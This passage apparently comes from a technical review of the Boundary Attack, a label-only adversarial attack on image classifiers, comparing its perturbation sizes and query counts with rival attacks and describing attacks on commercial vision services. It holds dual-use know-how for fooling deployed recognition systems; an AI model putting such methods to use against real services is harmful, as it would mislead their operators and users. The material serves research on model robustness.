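| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The Boundary Attack came first on CIFAR-10, by a hair, and second on the other four networks.

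The targeted test compared the Boundary Attack with one other attack on three networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target was the next label in the list, so an image of a 3 had to be classified as a 4. On ImageNet, the target was a random label, the same for both attacks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Boundary Attack | 6.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

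Here the Boundary Attack did worse every time, with perturbations 16%, 5% and 32% longer. On VGG-19, its targeted perturbations were nearly six times as long as its untargeted ones. An untargeted attack on ImageNet can be easy because many of the thousand labels are similar. Brunner and colleagues give the example of changing the label from Egyptian cat to Persian cat.

### Changes smaller than one brightness level

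Multiplying the square root of a score by 255 gives the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value, in brightness levels. The next table applies this conversion, which is not in the paper, to the untargeted results.

| Network | Boundary Attack | Best gradient-based attack | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.3 levels | 12.0 (Carlini and Wagner) | +28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.61 (DeepFool) | −2% |
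| VGG-19 | 0.14 | 0.11 (DeepFool) | +24% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.08 | 0.07 (DeepFool) | +15% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.07 | 0.06 (DeepFool) | +12% |

The conversion assumes that the scores refer to pixel values between 0 and 1. A later paper from the same group, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), supports this. It reports a median L2 length of 0.13 for its best attack on ResNet-50, close to the 0.12 that the 2017 score of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ converts to.

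An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole levels, so saving the adversarial image rounds away any change below half a level. With a typical change of 0.08 levels, at most 2.6% of the values can have moved by half a level or more, however the changes are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, practically none have. Saving the median ResNet-50 result as an 8-bit file could therefore restore the original image exactly, along with its correct label.

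The ImageNet perturbations from DeepFool and from Carlini and Wagner's attack are just as fragile, so the comparison between attacks is still fair. It compares distances to the boundary of a network that accepts fractional pixel values. That is a sensible way to measure robustness, but it is weak evidence of what someone could upload to a website.

If the attacker made the perturbation about twelve times as long, the typical change would be a full level. The perturbation would survive rounding much better, and people would still hardly notice it. So the last part of the walk, which takes most of the 1.2 million queries, is mostly unnecessary for a practical attack on such a network.

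### What "competitive" means

Brendel and colleagues describe the attack as competitive with the best gradient-based attacks. This is fair for the size of the final perturbation. Using only predicted labels, the attack produced perturbations whose length was within 28% of the best rival's on every network in the untargeted test. The description does not hold for computation, since DeepFool needed far less, only a few dozen passes through ResNet-50.

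The wins over Carlini and Wagner's attack deserve some caution. That attack was run with its default settings and did worse than DeepFool, a much simpler method, on four of the five networks. The 2019 paper tried up to 96 settings for it and found that changing its step size by a factor of ten could worsen its results by almost 50%. After tuning, its median on ResNet-50 was 0.14, compared with 0.18 in the 2017 table. The two papers used different sets of images, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the default settings probably made its results worse.

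On MNIST, too, the Boundary Attack may have found perturbations much longer than the minimum. In 2017 it reached a median length of 1.81 on a distilled network, while the 2019 attack reached 1.07. The two papers may have used different trained copies of the network, but the difference in length is large.

### Tests on commercial services

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The researchers chose photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them to squares and shrank them to 100 × 100 pixels. The attack succeeded if the model returned a different brand or person, or none at all.

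The paper shows five adversarial images for each model. Clarifai's models were harder to fool than VGG-19. A few images, such as those with the Shell and SAP logos, had perturbation scores around 10⁻⁷, but most scores were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². That corresponds to a typical change of 8 to 25 brightness levels, about 60 to 190 times the change that VGG-19 needed. The paper describes the noise as slightly noticeable in some images, and most pairs of original and adversarial images as close to indistinguishable. That is believable for a change of 8 levels, but at 25 levels most people would see the noise in a plain background.

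The very small perturbations are puzzling. If the service received ordinary image files, a score of 10⁻⁷ allows changes to only about 195 of the 30,000 values, by one level each. Perhaps these two photographs were already close to a boundary. "None" counted as success, so if Clarifai left out brands below some confidence level, a logo just above that level would have needed only a small change to be left out.

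The examples show that the attack can work on a commercial system whose design and training data the attacker doesn't know. They don't show how often it works, because the researchers picked the images and didn't report how many they tried or how many queries each took. Even five successes on five randomly chosen images would be weak evidence of a high success rate, since an attack that works on only 55% of images would succeed on all five about one time in twenty.

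Brunner and colleagues later reported query counts for two attacks on Google's Cloud Vision service, using their biased version of the Boundary Attack, which favours directions that seem likely to work. To get a picture of a person labelled as a bear, they required the word "bear" in the top label and no label such as "face", "skin" or "person" anywhere in the output. This took 346 queries and left a visible perturbation that they thought would still fool an unsuspecting person. In a street scene, they removed "pedestrian" and related labels with 1,000 queries. These are also single examples, but they make good use of the attack's ability to work with any yes-or-no criterion.

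### Results with a limited number of queries

Real services charge for queries and limit their rate. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1.2 million queries would take about eleven hours, and the service might detect so many nearly identical images long before then.

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and OPT, using the published code and recommended settings for the latter two. They attacked 1,000 images from each of the smaller datasets and 100 from ImageNet. The table gives the median L2 distance after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

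| Test | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 6.14 → 5.45 → 1.50 | 6.79 → 3.76 → 2.07 | 2.46 → 1.67 → 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), untargeted | 2.78 → 2.34 → 0.27 | 2.07 → 0.77 → 0.29 | 0.56 → 0.21 → 0.13 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), untargeted | 36.86 → 31.95 → 2.71 | 33.60 → 13.91 → 5.26 | 9.75 → 2.30 → 0.84 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), targeted | 87.49 → 82.91 → 40.92 | 84.38 → 71.83 → 53.78 | 71.99 → 38.79 → 10.95 |

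HopSkipJump reached smaller distances than the Boundary Attack throughout. On ImageNet, its distance after 5,000 queries was smaller than the Boundary Attack's after 20,000. A distance of 31.95 is a typical change of 21 brightness levels, which is plainly visible, while 2.30 is about 1.5 levels. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack had almost caught up by 20,000 queries, so HopSkipJump's advantage there was speed rather than a better final result.

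The order of the other two depends on the query budget, so reporting results at only one budget would be misleading. OPT was ahead of the Boundary Attack in all four rows at 5,000 queries and behind in all four at 20,000.

Brunner and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception-v3. Their limit of 25.89 for a successful attack is high because it allows a typical change of nearly 13 levels.

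| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Transfer-based attack | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Boundary Attack | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 10% | 48% | 85% |

The 33% somewhat overstates how well the original attack performs, because Brunner and colleagues ran it with their own step sizes, their own adjustment scheme and a starting image close to the original image. They remark that it did better than in earlier papers.

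The biased version adds smooth Perlin noise, a mask, and gradients from a substitute network. The mask multiplies the noise at each pixel value by the current difference from the original, so the attack doesn't change parts of the image that already match it. The mask alone raised the success rate from 33% to 44%. The mask and Perlin noise together raised it to 80%, and the substitute's gradients added another five points. The substitute was weak, as the transfer-based attack's success rate of only 9% shows.

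### The slow start

Oddly, in Chen and colleagues' results, the Boundary Attack's distance in untargeted attacks on ImageNet fell by only 13% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then by 92% between 5,000 and 20,000.

The flat-boundary model doesn't predict this. In the model, 1/r² grows at a constant rate while the distance r is much larger than the smallest possible distance D. In the measurements, 1/r² grew about 150 times faster in the second period than in the first. If D is 0.84, the distance HopSkipJump reached, the model predicts that ideal step sizes would have reduced the distance from 36.86 to about 14 by the 5,000th query, but the measured distance was 31.95. A smaller D would make the mismatch worse. None of these calculations are in the papers.

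Progress was slow at first on small images as well as on ImageNet. Across all six untargeted tests, the distance fell by between 11% and 18% from 1,000 to 5,000 queries, although an ImageNet image has 192 times as many values as an MNIST image. In the model, the time a walk needs is proportional to the number of values, so the distance in an MNIST run should have fallen to about 2.0 by 5,000 queries, not 5.45. The shape of ImageNet boundaries might explain the slow start on ImageNet, since progress would match the measurements if the boundary near the noisy starting images faced the original more squarely than the model assumes, at an angle θ of 84° instead of 89°. But that would not explain the slow start on the smaller images.

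The delay lasts about as long for every image size, so it seems to come from the program rather than the geometry, most likely from slow step-size adjustment. The untargeted runs started by adding noise until the label changed, which leaves the image almost exactly on the boundary. The default ε is far too large there, and on ImageNet the program has to divide it by 1.5 about five times before a tenth of the attempts succeed. If the program records a result only at every tenth step, these reductions take 1,500 steps when it waits for 30 results before each one, or 5,000 when it waits for 100.

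Other experiments fit this explanation. In the low-frequency study by Guo, Frank and Weinberger, the ordinary Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,020 queries to reach a distance of 12.27 on ResNet-50, while Chen and colleagues' runs were still at 31.95 after 5,000. Brunner and colleagues found that the original adjustment scheme did harm below 15,000 queries. Recording δ and ε during a run would be an easy check. If the explanation is right, some of HopSkipJump's early lead comes from the Boundary Attack's poor settings and not from the random walk itself.

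### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

The strictest query limit, 1,000 per image, came from a public contest that the attack's inventors helped to organise. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted either defended networks or label-only attacks, and the organisers ran them against each other on 64 × 64 images from 200 categories. An attack's score was the median L2 distance against the five best defences.

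The rules favored the Boundary Attack in one respect, because they required every network to return the same output for the same image each time and did not let it store earlier queries. Defenses therefore could not hinder the attack by adding random noise or detecting suspicious queries.

1,000 queries were far too few for the attack without biases. Brunner and colleagues entered the targeted contest and measured a median distance of 20.2 for it, a typical change of 46 brightness levels. In the example they show, the starting image is still clearly visible. Biasing the attack with Perlin noise and gradients from two substitute networks reduced the median distance to 9.5, and this version took second place.

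They also tried pure guessing in the untargeted contest, drawing random perturbations of a fixed length and reducing that length whenever one worked. This reached 11.15 with independent pixel noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise, which was good enough for the top ten. With so few queries, choosing good noise can matter more than designing a clever random walk.

The organisers supplied the Boundary Attack as a baseline and report that the winning entries vastly outperformed the baselines. The winning untargeted entry, by Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, computed promising directions with eleven substitute networks, searched along each for the decision boundary, and kept the closest adversarial image. It then refined that image with a boundary attack. The substitute networks were therefore used in the early stage of the search, where the random walk is weakest. Second place went to the Evolutionary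 Attack.

### A successor that uses gradients

In 2019, Brendel and colleagues kept the route along the boundary but dropped the restriction to labels. Their new attack also starts from an adversarial image far from the original and follows the boundary inwards. At each step, it computes the gradient of the difference between the two competing scores, which gives the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the step that brings the image as close to the original as possible, while

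- keeping every pixel value valid,
- landing on the boundary, if the boundary is flat nearby,
- and staying within a maximum step length, the trust region.

Unlike in the Boundary Attack, the local flat approximation therefore determines the direction of the step.

The new attack usually converges within 10 to 1,000 queries, and for L2 distance it is generally close to convergence after 10 to 20. Each query returns a gradient as well as a prediction. The gradient shows which way the boundary faces, so the lack of that information accounts for nearly all of the queries the original attack needs.

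This route also helps against defences that mask gradients. They often do so around ordinary images, whereas gradients at the boundary, where the scores have to change, tend to be more reliable. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial images, the new attack's perturbations had a median L2 length of 1.15, while Carlini and Wagner's attack got no lower than 3.24 even after tuning. On the undefended ResNet-50, the difference was only 0.13 to 0.14.

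Attacks that used gradients still depended on luck. With one run per image instead of five, and a single setting, their results were 15% to 19% worse. The single setting accounted for only about 4%.

The new attack can't replace the Boundary Attack where only labels are available, and it needs a differentiable criterion. But a researcher who has the network's weights now has little reason to run the Boundary Attack.

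### Where the attack stands now

Recent papers usually cite the Boundary Attack without running it. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) calls it seminal but names CGBA and CGBA-H as the state of the art. These attacks estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary and then search along a semicircle. If the boundary is flat, this search finds the nearest adversarial point in the plane of the semicircle. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) attacks ResNet-50 and ViT-B, a transformer network for images, and uses HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and GeoDA as its general label-only benchmarks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* identifies starting points that are hard to improve with fewer than 100 queries as a problem. The Boundary Attack makes very little progress in that many queries.

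*Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners* (2025) ran the original Boundary Attack on networks fine-tuned with different learning rules. Among those trained in the usual way, the attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6% for AlexNet, 22% for VGG-16 and 9% for ResNet-18. HopSkipJump cut it to 13%, 19% and 16%. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump reduced accuracy more than the Boundary Attack did for AlexNet and VGG-16. These results don't show which attack is stronger, because the accuracies are all close to multiples of 1/32. This suggests that each test used only 32 images, so a single image would change the result by about three percentage points.

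*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* has the broadest recent comparison. It covers 13 earlier attacks, including two derived from the Boundary Attack but not the Boundary Attack itself. The table gives the mean L2 distance over 1,000 ImageNet images for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 and on Swin, a transformer network.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
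|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 28.44 | 14.19 | 29.37 | 14.08 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 42.66 | 10.84 | 49.24 | 15.74 |
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
| PARS-OPT | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

The paper's own method, PARS-OPT, searches for the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary, carries momentum over from earlier steps, and here also uses gradients from two substitute networks. The Biased Boundary Attack uses one substitute network. It does well at first, but by 10,000 queries it ranks last of the 13 attacks on Inception-v4 and tenth on Swin. Brunner and colleagues had warned that their step-size scheme wastes queries at about that point.

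HopSkipJump beat the Boundary Attack at every query budget Chen and colleagues tried, yet it ranks only tenth on Inception-v4 and eighth on Swin. The Boundary Attack would therefore probably finish at or near the bottom on such networks with 10,000 queries, though this inference combines results from different papers. In the L-AutoDA experiments on CIFAR-10, however, the Boundary Attack did better than HopSkipJump.

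Newer attacks easily beat HopSkipJump in some tests. In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) gave each attack 10,000 queries and let it change each pixel value by at most 0.05. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump succeeded on 12.7% of images, while their best attack succeeded on 99.3% with a median of 273 queries. That attack only tries adding or subtracting the same amount at every pixel value, which suits a limit on the largest single change. The Boundary Attack minimises L2 distance, so it would be at a disadvantage in such a test whatever its query budget.
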